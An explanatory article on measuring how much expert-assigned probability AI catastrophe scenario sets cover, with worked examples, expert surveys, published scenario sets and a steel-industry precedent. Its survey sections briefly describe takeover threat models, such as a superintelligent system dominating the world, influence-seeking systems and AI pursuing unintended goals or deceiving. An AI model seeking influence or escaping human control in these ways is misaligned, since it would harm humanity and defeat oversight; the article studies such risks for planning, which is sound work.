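# Testing whether AI catastrophe scenarios cover the probability experts assign

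## What it means for a scenario set to cover the probability

In scenario planning, a group describes a few ways the future could unfold and works out what it would do in each. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the method to Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who used it in the 1950s to lay out different paths to nuclear war. Planners at General Electric and Royal Dutch Shell adapted it for business in the early 1970s. Governments and research institutes now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published in 2026, contains five scenarios that range from a slowdown in AI progress to a take-off. It also lists other critical uncertainties, such as whether AI will remain controllable and how far nations will cooperate.

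Some groups plan in this way for AI catastrophe, meaning an outcome such as the death of a large part of humanity or a lasting loss of human control over AI. These groups have to leave out most conceivable futures. If they do so before anyone has estimated how likely those futures are, nobody knows whether the chosen scenarios hold most of the probability or only a small part of it. One way to find out is to ask experts for probabilities through a structured procedure (elicitation), use their answers to calculate a probability for every future the group could have described, and add up the probabilities of the ones it did describe.

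### Hypotheses, combinations and their probabilities

The test starts from hypotheses, which are statements about the future that are either true or false in a given scenario. A combination assigns true or false to every hypothesis, so N hypotheses give 2^N combinations. *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) defines a scenario in much the same way, as one outcome for each uncertain factor, but allows a factor to have more than two outcomes.

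Consider an example with three hypotheses and fictitious numbers:

- F: AI progress speeds up sharply.
- M: leading systems pursue unintended goals.
- C: one actor controls the most capable AI.

Each of the eight combinations has a three-digit code that shows whether F, M and C, in that order, are true (1) or false (0). A planning group has written scenarios for 111, 010, 001 and 000. These four are its scenario set, and the other four are excluded combinations.

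| Combination | What it would look like | In the set? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | One company or state pulls far ahead in a rapid advance, with systems that work towards goals it did not intend | Yes | 0.15 |
| 110 | Several rivals advance rapidly side by side, and their leading systems pursue unintended goals | No | 0.10 |
| 101 | One actor pulls far ahead with systems that do what it wants, whatever that is | No | 0.15 |
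| 011 | Without any sharp speed-up, one actor comes to control the best systems, which pursue unintended goals | No | 0.05 |
| 100 | Several actors advance rapidly, with systems that do what their developers intend | No | 0.10 |
| 010 | Progress stays gradual and many actors share the lead, but their systems pursue unintended goals | Yes | 0.10 |
| 001 | Progress stays gradual, systems behave as intended, and one actor ends up controlling the best of them | Yes | 0.05 |
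| 000 | AI develops gradually as a competitive industry whose products behave as intended | Yes | 0.30 |

The last column is a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination. These probabilities add up to 1, and any other probability involving the three hypotheses can be calculated from them. The marginal probability of a hypothesis, meaning its probability regardless of the other two, is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations in which it is true (Roponen and Salo, 2023, *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*). For F, this is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.50. For M and C, it is 0.40 each.

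A conditional probability is the probability of one hypothesis given that another is true or false. F and M are both true in 111 and 110, which have a combined probability of 0.25, so the probability of M given F is 0.25/0.50, or 50%. The probability of M given that F is false is 0.15/0.50, or 30%. Experts who gave these numbers would therefore believe that unintended goals are more likely if progress speeds up.

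Because of dependencies like this, the test needs more than marginal probabilities. If the three marginals stayed at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40 but the hypotheses were independent, the probability of 000 would drop from 0.30 to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. The four scenarios together would then hold 50% of the probability, compared with 60% under the joint distribution in the table.

### Coverage and catastrophe coverage

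Coverage is the total probability of the combinations in the scenario set. Writing p(s) for the probability of combination s:

coverage = Σ p(s), over the scenarios s in the set = 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.60

The missing 40% would be hard to spot by reading the four scenarios, because each hypothesis is true in at least one and false in at least one other, which makes the set look balanced. But F is true only in 111, where M and C are also true. The group has, perhaps without meaning to, planned for a sharp speed-up only when it occurs together with the other two developments. Its scenarios cover 0.15 of the 0.50 probability that F is true, or 30%, compared with 90% of the probability that F is false.

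A group that worries about catastrophe will care more about some missing combinations than others. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a list of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Here the consequence can be a single number, q(s), the chance of catastrophe if combination s occurs. The product p(s)q(s) is then the probability that s occurs and ends in catastrophe.

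| Combination | In the set? | p(s) | q(s) | p(s)q(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| 110 | No | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 101 | No | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| 011 | No | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 100 | No | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 010 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 001 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 000 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| All eight | | 1.00 | | 0.173 |

Catastrophe coverage is the share of the total probability of catastrophe that falls within the scenario set:

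catastrophe coverage = Σ p(s)q(s) over the set ÷ Σ p(s)q(s) over all combinations

For the four scenarios the upper sum is 0.060 + 0.015 + 0.005 + 0.003 = 0.083, and 0.083/0.173 is 48%.

Catastrophe coverage is lower than the 60% coverage because the excluded combinations are, on average, more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe averages 0.083/0.60, or about 14%, inside the set and 0.090/0.40, or about 23%, outside it. Half of the covered probability comes from 000, the benign future, which contributes less than 2% of the probability of catastrophe. Two of the excluded combinations, 110 and 101, account for a quarter of the total probability but 40% of the probability of catastrophe. A set made up of a few improbable but very dangerous combinations would instead have low coverage and high catastrophe coverage.

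The two measures can also lead to different choices if the group has time to write a fifth scenario. Adding 101 would raise coverage the most, to 75%, and would bring catastrophe coverage to 65%. Adding 110 would raise coverage only to 70% but catastrophe coverage to 71%. Since catastrophe coverage is a share, it stays the same if every q(s) doubles. Two experts who agree about p(s) would therefore get the same figure even if one thought every combination was twice as dangerous as the other did.

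One published rule of thumb sets the threshold for sufficient coverage at 70% to 80%, which the example would fail. Researchers on nuclear waste repositories, who have to convince regulators that a site will stay safe for thousands of years, base the threshold on the decision instead. *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2019) defines a set as comprehensive when the remaining uncertainty is small enough to settle whether the system is safe. Suppose the planning group had estimated q(s) only for its own four scenarios. These would contribute 0.083 to the probability of catastrophe, and the other 0.40 of the probability could contribute between 0 and 0.40. The overall probability of catastrophe would then lie between 8% and 48%, which is too wide a range to settle much.

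### Two kinds of gap

A scenario set can fail to cover a future for two reasons. The group may have listed all the relevant hypotheses but left out a combination of them, as it did with 101. Or the future may depend on a hypothesis that nobody listed.

The same distinction appears in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, a review by Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018). They wrote it partly because the Finnish nuclear regulator had remarked that current scenario approaches for the planned repository at Olkiluoto might not be comprehensive. Analysts first list the factors that influence a repository, such as groundwater flow and the temperature of the clay around the waste canisters, and then generate scenarios from the states of those factors. If they leave out a combination of states, they can in principle add it, because with enough computing power they can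 run through every combination of a finite list. But Tosoni and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to determine whether a significant factor is missing from the list.

The coverage calculation cannot reveal a factor that the planning group overlooked. Suppose that nobody in the group thought of a war between the states that lead in AI. The eight probabilities would still add up to 1, and coverage would still be 60%. Each combination is a category of many futures, just as Kaplan and Garrick observed that "pipe break" in a reactor study includes breaks of every kind and size. The category 111 therefore contains futures with a war and futures without one. If the group set all four of its scenarios in peacetime, and the chance of war is one quarter in every combination, then the futures it described have a combined probability of only 45%, which is 15 points below the calculated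 coverage.

Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of and giving it a probability like any other. They considered this slightly more than a logical trick, because it requires analysts to ask what evidence they have about these scenarios. Analysts always have one piece of evidence, which is that no such scenario has happened yet. The problem has persisted, though, and Garrick later named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out over all others.

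### Why groups keep few scenarios

As factors are added, the number of combinations soon exceeds what anyone can write about. Ten yes-or-no hypotheses give 1,024 combinations, and Salo and colleagues calculate that ten factors with five outcomes each give about 9.7 million. Each scenario takes experts time to develop and requires attention from the decision-makers who have to absorb it. Salo and colleagues report that public policy and corporate studies that rely mainly on consulting experts usually develop between four and eight scenarios.

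According to Roponen and Salo, a richer description makes a scenario more captivating but also increases the number of scenarios needed to span the uncertainties. Most qualitative methods instead use a few widely different scenarios, in the hope that a strategy that does tolerably well in all of them will also do so in the futures between them. A common procedure is to pick the two most important uncertainties, give each two extreme outcomes, and write one scenario for each of the four combinations.

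This is a sensible way to stretch people's thinking, and the omissions may do little harm there. Salo and colleagues see a danger in using such a set to judge how large a risk is, because analysts may underestimate or entirely neglect the risk in scenarios that nobody constructed. The four-cell procedure covers every combination of its two chosen uncertainties, but it leaves the answers to all the other hypotheses to whoever writes the stories.

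### The objection that scenarios should carry no probabilities

Many scenario planners would reject the coverage test because they think nobody should attach probabilities to scenarios. Most practitioners have held this view for decades. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric put intuitive probabilities on its early scenarios, but Wilson later gave up the practice under the influence of Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work and is said to have called probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

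Shell's planners found that assigning probabilities to scenarios distracted participants and discouraged them from looking closely at futures that seemed unlikely but could do great damage. Millett, who disagrees with the objection to assigning probabilities, reports other reasons its supporters give: numbers suggest a precision that nobody has, and teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, and to spend less effort debating precise probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

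The theoretical part of the case goes back to the economist G. L. S. Shackle, whose work Derbyshire recommends as a foundation for the field in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*. Shackle argued that probabilities get their meaning from frequencies, and that frequencies require many similar trials. A "crucial" decision changes the circumstances in which it is made, so nobody can repeat it. Derbyshire's example is Shell's decision to cut capacity ahead of the oil crises of the 1970s. The arrival of very capable AI seems at least as unrepeatable.

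Shackle also had an argument against people who avoid the need for frequencies by treating probabilities as degrees of belief. Because probabilities must add up to 1, someone who thinks of a new possibility has to lower the probabilities of the old ones, even though they have learned nothing that counts against them. On this view, a catch-all does not help, because it only records that the list may be incomplete, and each new possibility taken from it still forces a revision. Shackle proposed measuring disbelief instead. People rate how surprised they would be by each outcome, from not at all to utterly astonished. These ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so someone who would not be surprised by 101 can keep that rating when they think of other outcomes.

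Kaplan and Garrick answered the first of Shackle's arguments by proposing to use frequencies only to calibrate the probability scale. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person feels that a blind draw from a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000 will produce a number no higher than 632. The person can then use that scale for an event that will happen only once. This makes the numbers meaningful but not necessarily accurate, and when events can't be repeated, there is little prospect of checking whether the experts who supplied the numbers are reliable.

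The argument from adding up is weaker against combinations of yes-or-no hypotheses than against an open list of outcomes. F is either true or false, so the eight combinations cover every possibility. A newly recognised hypothesis, such as the war between leading states, splits each combination in two, and the probabilities of the two parts of 101 can still add up to 0.15. Roponen and Salo defend their own method in a similar way, noting that analysts can add factors or subdivide outcomes without discarding earlier judgements. Shackle's worry still applies to how experts form their judgements, because an expert who had never considered a war when giving 0.15 may well want to change the number after considering one.

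A group that refuses to state probabilities still makes judgements about them. Practitioners often recommend treating all the scenarios in a set as equally likely. Taken literally, and with nothing reserved for any other future, this would give 25% to each of the planning group's four scenarios and zero to 101. Few groups that do publish numbers leave much more room for other futures. For example, appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* gives 5% to a plateau in AI capabilities over the next 36 months, 50% to continued progress and 45% to accelerated progress, which add up to 100%. Millett, drawing on more than 100 scenario projects, adds that teams and executives do not treat scenarios equally but gravitate towards the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the organisation's culture and wishful thinking.

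Shell's experience is a good reason not to show participants percentages when they discuss a scenario. It is a weaker reason not to collect probabilities earlier, when the group decides which scenarios to write, because nobody will closely examine a future the group has already dropped. A group could elicit probabilities for all eight combinations, find that 110 accounts for 23% of the probability its experts assign to catastrophe, write that scenario, and then give its planners all five scenarios without the probabilities.

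## What AI experts' own numbers say about existing scenario sets

Surveys have collected many probabilities from AI experts, and several groups have published sets of AI scenarios, but the probabilities are hard to match to the scenario sets. In the surveys described below, experts gave probabilities for prewritten scenarios or single risks. The groups that worked with combinations did not assign probabilities to them.

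### Five scenarios and an "other" option

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then gave the probability that each of five scenarios was what had happened, with a catch-all labelled "other scenarios" for everything else. The five were:

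- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking systems:** developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence. Once these are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
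- **War:** developments in AI turn a war between humans into an existential catastrophe. The immediate cause is something people do deliberately, such as using nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.
- **Misuse:** one or more actors intentionally misuse AI, outside a war of that kind.

The survey is six years old and predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what experts believe today. Its design is still useful because a question that assumes a catastrophe has occurred measures catastrophe coverage directly, without separate estimates of p(s) and q(s).

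Experts assigned a mean of 25% of the probability of catastrophe to "other" and between 15% and 18% to each of the five scenarios. The five scenarios together therefore covered about 75%, in the middle of the 70% to 80% range considered sufficient under one rule of thumb. The medians were lower, at 20% for "other" and 10% to 12.5% for each scenario. They cannot be used to calculate coverage because they do not add up to 100%. Even if every scenario had a median of 12.5%, the total would be only 82.5%. Medians become more misleading when experts are split into camps.

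These experts disagreed a great deal. Each of the five scenarios had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. For Superintelligence, a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%. Answers were on average 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option, that distance would have been about 28 points. If a planning group had written only the Superintelligence scenario, its catastrophe coverage would have been at least 70% by one respondent's numbers and 5% or less by many others'.

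Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die), the median rating was 2.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that the survey's scenarios were not mutually exclusive, one of several limitations they listed. Their wording removed some overlaps, for example by defining misuse to exclude war. But a war could also give an influence-seeking system its opportunity, and respondents may have counted that future under either scenario. This overlap makes the figures for individual scenarios less reliable, but it affects the total less, because a future that fits two of the five scenarios is covered either way. The boundary between the five and "other" matters more for coverage. One respondent might count a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI as misuse, while another puts it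 under "other".

The definition of catastrophe was also broader than some respondents may have realised. It included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The survey's designers meant to include such cases but accepted that the instructions did not make this clear.

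The 25% assigned to "other" shows that the listed scenarios left a gap, but it doesn't identify what was missing. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which nobody had written up publicly. Anyone adding a sixth scenario would need to know whether the 25% belonged mostly to one neglected scenario or to dozens of minor ones. The true gap may also have been larger, since people tend to underestimate the probability of possibilities that a list doesn't spell out.

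Shackle complained that each new possibility forces people to lower the probabilities of the old ones, and this may have happened with the Superintelligence scenario. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for it since their first year in the field. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the four years before the survey. The survey's designers noted that respondents may have lowered the number because they had more alternatives to consider, not because they had come to doubt that a single system could take over quickly.

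### Twenty-four risks rated one at a time

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent survey that divided the subject much more finely. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

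Participants rated 24 risks from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this once for a business-as-usual future, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", in which these bodies make cost-effective efforts.

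Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. These two risks are among the five with the highest average severity across all levels of harm. Of the other three, the centralisation of power had an 18.0% chance of catastrophe, competitive dynamics between developers or states had 16.6%, and false information had 12.8%. With mitigations, the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%, but all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

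Here, "catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms or privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also cite forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A group that plans for human extinction or a lasting loss of control therefore cannot use the Delphi figures as its q(s).

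The figures may also be too high even for the broad definition. The experts rated risks in their own fields, which may be the ones they worry about most, and some had nominated themselves for the study. Saeri and colleagues also note that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do.

### What single-risk figures leave open

It is tempting to conclude from 18 risks of at least 10% each that some catastrophe is very likely. Saeri and colleagues warn against this in a footnote, which explains that they did not assess the probability of at least one catastrophe and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Their figures do set limits on it. The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of the most probable one, and it cannot be higher than the sum of all the chances or 100%, whichever is less:

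max pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, Σ pᵢ)

The chance of at least one catastrophe under business as usual could be anywhere from 21.5% to 100%. The lower limit would be correct if every other catastrophe happened only in futures where dangerous capabilities also caused one. The upper limit is 100% because 18 risks at 10% and six at 5% already add up to 210%.

If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be near the top of this range. The chance of avoiding all 24 would be at most 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.11, so the chance of at least one would be at least 89%. Using the five exact figures given above in place of 10% raises this minimum to 93%.

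Independence is a poor assumption here, though. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps someone synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics are a risk mainly because they lead developers to release unsafe systems, whose failures could count under several other headings. The experts' beliefs probably imply a figure well below 93%, but the survey cannot show how far below.

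The same problem prevents anyone from using the study to check a scenario set. Suppose a group plans for only two of the 24 risks: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. A future counts as covered if at least one of the two causes a catastrophe. The group's catastrophe coverage could be 100%, if the other 22 risks never cause a catastrophe unless one of these two does too. It could be as low as 21.5%, if the two always occur together and at least one of the other risks causes a catastrophe in every remaining future. If all 24 risks were independent, it would be about 40%.

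A conditional question would narrow this down. Suppose experts were asked how likely dangerous capabilities are to cause a catastrophe, given that weapons and cyberattacks do. If they answered 80%, the probability of both would be 0.21 × 0.80 = 0.168, and the chance of at least one would be 0.215 + 0.210 − 0.168, or about 26%. If they answered 21.5%, which would make the two independent, the chance of at least one would be 38%.

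The Delphi study did collect conditional probabilities, but they depend on whether governments and organisations take further measures, so they don't show how one risk affects another. Experts did not say how likely further measures were. If a group thought that taking and not taking them were equally likely and the only possibilities, its overall figure for dangerous capabilities would be halfway between 21.5% and 12%, or about 17%.

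Sarma and colleagues give a more practical reason for using conditional forecasts. They argue that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because a single probability does not show how their decisions would change it. They would rather ask how capabilities would develop under different investment or diplomatic choices. They also describe the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025. Researchers question the same experts repeatedly, so they can track how individuals change their minds. Repeated surveys would suit conditional questions well, because once a condition comes true, such as a new agreement between governments, researchers can start to check the probabilities that depended on it.

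### Four responses to advanced AI

Scenario sets have the opposite weakness. Their authors think about how developments combine but do not say how likely the combinations are.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways states could respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers extinction a likely result of the current course of AI development. In Off Switch and Halt, governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them. In US National Project, the US government races to build the most advanced systems and gain control of AI development worldwide. In Light-Touch, private companies continue to lead, with little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, states slow each other down by threatening to interfere with rival projects.

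Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings express q(s) in words. Without p(s), nobody can tell how much of the total risk the four scenarios contain.

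The set can be rebuilt from three yes-or-no hypotheses: that governments agree to restrict dangerous AI, that the US government runs a project to dominate it, and that states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. All three are false in Light-Touch, and exactly one is true in each of the other scenarios. The set has no separate scenario for any of the four combinations in which two or more are true.

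At least one of these combinations is plausible, because a US race for a decisive advantage would give rivals a strong motive to threaten sabotage. Barnett and Scher write that such threats could arise during a US National Project. They rate the risk of war as high in each scenario, and it could well be higher if the two coincided. If so, leaving out the combination would lower catastrophe coverage by more than its probability alone suggests.

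Barnett and Scher call their scenarios illustrative and expect reality to be a mixture of them. They use the set mainly to organise about 400 research questions, which does not require it to be complete. They consider Light-Touch and Threat of Sabotage somewhat likely, but spend less time on them because they think neither is stable or safe enough. Their diagram of how one scenario could lead to another assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, so it leaves out the futures that a test of catastrophe coverage needs to count.

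### Four positions on twelve combinations

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues sorts expert opinion by three disputed questions: whether scaling up current methods will be enough to reach human-level AI, whether such AI would transform the economy quickly or slowly, and whether its capabilities would then improve rapidly, improve gradually, or run into persistent bottlenecks. These questions have two, two and three possible answers, which make 12 combinations.

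The review's summary table lists four positions. "Scaling maximalists" think current methods are enough and expect rapid change on the other two questions. Two groups of "paradigm shift advocates" think new methods are needed but disagree about how radical the new methods must be. "Economic skeptics" expect slow economic change even if technical progress is fast.

Some positions leave a question open and so cover several combinations, but even on a generous reading the table omits two. In both, current methods are enough and AI transforms the economy quickly, but its capabilities improve gradually in one and run into bottlenecks in the other. Sarma and colleagues discuss gradual improvement with rapid adoption elsewhere in the review, and they note that even very early dates for human-level AI are compatible with gradual progress afterwards. They describe the four positions as idealised points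 on a spectrum and say that individual experts often hold hybrid views. These simplifications are reasonable for a table of opinions, but the review also suggests testing strategies against the positions. A planner who tested only against these four could miss a future in which AI transforms the economy quickly without a sudden jump in capabilities.

The review also sets aside a long stagnation in AI, though Sarma and colleagues consider one plausible and list possible causes, including a technical plateau, a shortage of credit and a public backlash. They explain that developing the scenario would shift the analysis from forecasts of human-level AI towards innovation policy and competitiveness.

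### Discarding combinations before estimating them

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, did write a stagnation scenario. It also published an unusually detailed account of how it narrowed a full list of combinations to a small set, so readers can examine individual exclusions.

The centre began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which it treated as either true or false:

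- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks.
- AI speeds up AI research at least threefold.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- A method exists for aligning systems too capable for humans to supervise, which the centre calls scalable alignment.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
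- Anyone can download a very powerful model (an open-weight model).
- The US and Chinese governments have both launched large projects to outpace each other.
- A binding agreement between at least 20 countries or regions restricts AI development.

Nine hypotheses give 512 combinations. The centre's staff went through pairs and triplets of hypotheses and discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They list four exclusions, shown here with the number of combinations each would remove if applied strictly:

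| What the centre excluded | Its reason | Combinations removed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-driven speed-up of research and no scalable alignment | Systems are less likely to become highly capable, so misalignment is a less critical concern | 128 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, without a multilateral agreement | The two cannot both be true | 64 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy, and the set had to stay manageable | 128 |
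| A US–China race without an AI-driven speed-up of research | AI would probably not become a national security priority | 128 |

The four overlap, and together they remove 302 of the 512 combinations, or 59%. Those 302 could be very unlikely, so the 59% doesn't measure the probability removed. But the centre published no estimate of that probability, and some of its reasons for removing the combinations have little to do with how likely they are.

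The clearest case is the exclusion of futures that combine powerful open-weight models with no large-scale misuse, a combination the centre says it left out "not because it is unlikely". Omitting a benign future may reduce catastrophe coverage only slightly, but it could greatly reduce ordinary coverage.

A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, as the centre defined them, can both be true if the front-runner is Chinese. The leading American developer would then be behind, and so less than a year ahead. Excluding the combination relies on an unstated assumption that the front-runner is American, in which case a developer a year ahead of everyone would also be a year ahead of China.

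Excluding the case where the US and China race but AI has not sped up research means forecasting how governments behave. Governments may start expensive projects because they expect AI to speed up research, even if it never does. Researchers could reasonably ask experts on US–China relations how likely that is.

Finally, the centre treated misalignment as less critical where AI does not greatly speed up research. The researchers surveyed in 2020 gave an average of at least 15% of the probability of catastrophe to the scenario in which systems pursue easy-to-measure goals, and that scenario, as described, does not require such a speed-up. Their answers do not show how much of that probability belongs to futures without a speed-up, but they are a reason to find out before setting those futures aside.

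After these exclusions, the centre grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised them with the help of 20 experts. The centre had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. After experts suggested that states might act more cautiously, it added a second ending in which the world stays divided without open war.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting five scenarios, which have alternative endings. They range from a plateau in AI capabilities to a rapid take-off, and a chart arranges them by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. One ending of the plateau scenario, "A Bright Winter", comes close to the benign future that the centre had excluded. In it, open models are widespread, though mostly older or smaller, and nobody uses AI to create a new bioweapon. The final set therefore does not strictly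 follow the four exclusions, and its coverage may be better than those exclusions suggest.

The Centre for Future Generations considered giving probabilities to the scenarios in *The future of AI* but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to explore each future rather than compare their likelihoods. It says it chose the scenarios partly as diverse and thought-provoking starting points for planning. As at Shell, these reasons apply to the finished scenarios and not to the earlier choice of what to discard.

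For that choice, the centre would have needed only one probability from experts for each of the four exclusions, rather than estimates for all 512 combinations. The total probability removed is at least the largest of these four numbers and at most their sum. If the answers had been 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, for example, the exclusions alone would have removed between 20% and 40% of the probability.

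## The steel-industry study that found a 60 percent gap

In 1990 and 1991, a French group planning for the steel industry spent several months considering how the industry might develop by 2005, and settled on six scenarios. It then ran Prob-Expert, a program that uses experts' answers to calculate a probability for every combination. The six scenarios accounted for only 40% of the probability, and each combination the group had left out was more likely than any it had kept.

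Godet, Monti and colleagues (2000) describe the study on a single page of their handbook of planning methods, *La caja de herramientas de la prospectiva estratégica*. In their view, such calculations serve partly to examine combinations that planners would otherwise exclude in advance.

### Six scenarios on five combinations

The group built its scenarios on three hypotheses:

- W: growth is weak, with GDP rising by less than 1.8% a year.
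- E: environmental pressures are strong.
- R: steel faces strong competition from rival materials.

The codes below work as in the fictitious AI example. Their digits stand for W, E and R, in that order. The three excluded combinations got their names only after the calculation.

| Combination | Scenario | In the set? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Ecological black | No | 0.237 |
| 110 | Green steel | No | 0.200 |
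| 011 | Green plastic | No | 0.164 |
| 010 | Ecological; Rosy steel | Yes | 0.147 |
| 101 | Black | Yes | 0.108 |
| 001 | Rosy plastic | Yes | 0.071 |
| 000 | Trend | Yes | 0.056 |
| 100 | Gloomy | Yes | 0.016 |

Ecological and Rosy steel are separate stories with the same code, so the six scenarios cover five of the eight combinations. The probabilities of these five add up to 0.398, and those of the other three add up to 0.601. The missing 0.001 is due to rounding.

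The group had excluded those three by ruling out two pairs of developments. It thought strong environmental pressure would be an unlikely luxury in a weak economy, which removed 111 and 110. It also thought environmental pressure would favour steel, so that other materials would no longer compete strongly with it, which removed 011 and, again, 111. Godet and colleagues answer the second argument by asking why nobody had imagined recyclable or biodegradable plastics.

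Both arguments give plausible reasons why two developments might tend not to coincide, but that isn't enough to expect that they rarely will. The Centre for Future Generations reasoned similarly when it discarded pairs of answers, such as a US–China race without an AI-driven speed-up of research. Ruling out one such pair removes a quarter of all combinations, however many hypotheses there are.

The 40% also depends on how one codes a story that doesn't mention a hypothesis. The handbook's one-line summaries of Black, Gloomy, Rosy steel and Rosy plastic mention only growth and competition. Together, these four stories include every combination of W and R, so if each left environmental pressure open, they would cover all eight combinations of the three hypotheses. But the handbook codes Black, Gloomy and Rosy plastic as futures without strong environmental pressure. It codes Rosy steel as a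 future with it, probably because the group expected such pressure to help steel. This coding fits the group's reasons for its exclusions. A steelmaker that had planned for Black would have prepared for a weak market and strong competitors, but not for strict environmental rules at the same time.

### How the program calculates the probabilities

Prob-Expert uses SMIC, a cross-impact method whose name is short for the French for "cross-impact systems and matrices". Cross-impact methods build scenarios from judgements of how each hypothesis affects the others. An early one, from 1968, asked experts for impact scores between −10 and +10 and used them to adjust the probabilities of events. Duperrin and Godet (1974), in *Prospective des systèmes*, a report for the French Atomic Energy Commission, objected that each adjustment formula gave a different result. Most of the methods also produced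 probabilities that contradicted each other, and Duperrin and Godet designed SMIC to avoid this.

A SMIC study normally starts with five or six hypotheses, because more would soon make the questionnaire too long. Godet and colleagues admit that it is hard to study a complex system with so few, and recommend using other methods first to choose them well. In the 1974 version, experts give the probability of each hypothesis, then its probability if one other hypothesis is true and if that other is false, repeating this for each of the others. That makes N + 2N(N − 1) questions for N hypotheses, which is 15 for three and 66 for six.

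The handbook recommends consulting more than 100 experts, usually by post. Only 25% to 30% tend to reply. The exercise takes about six weeks, although a group can do it together in a day.

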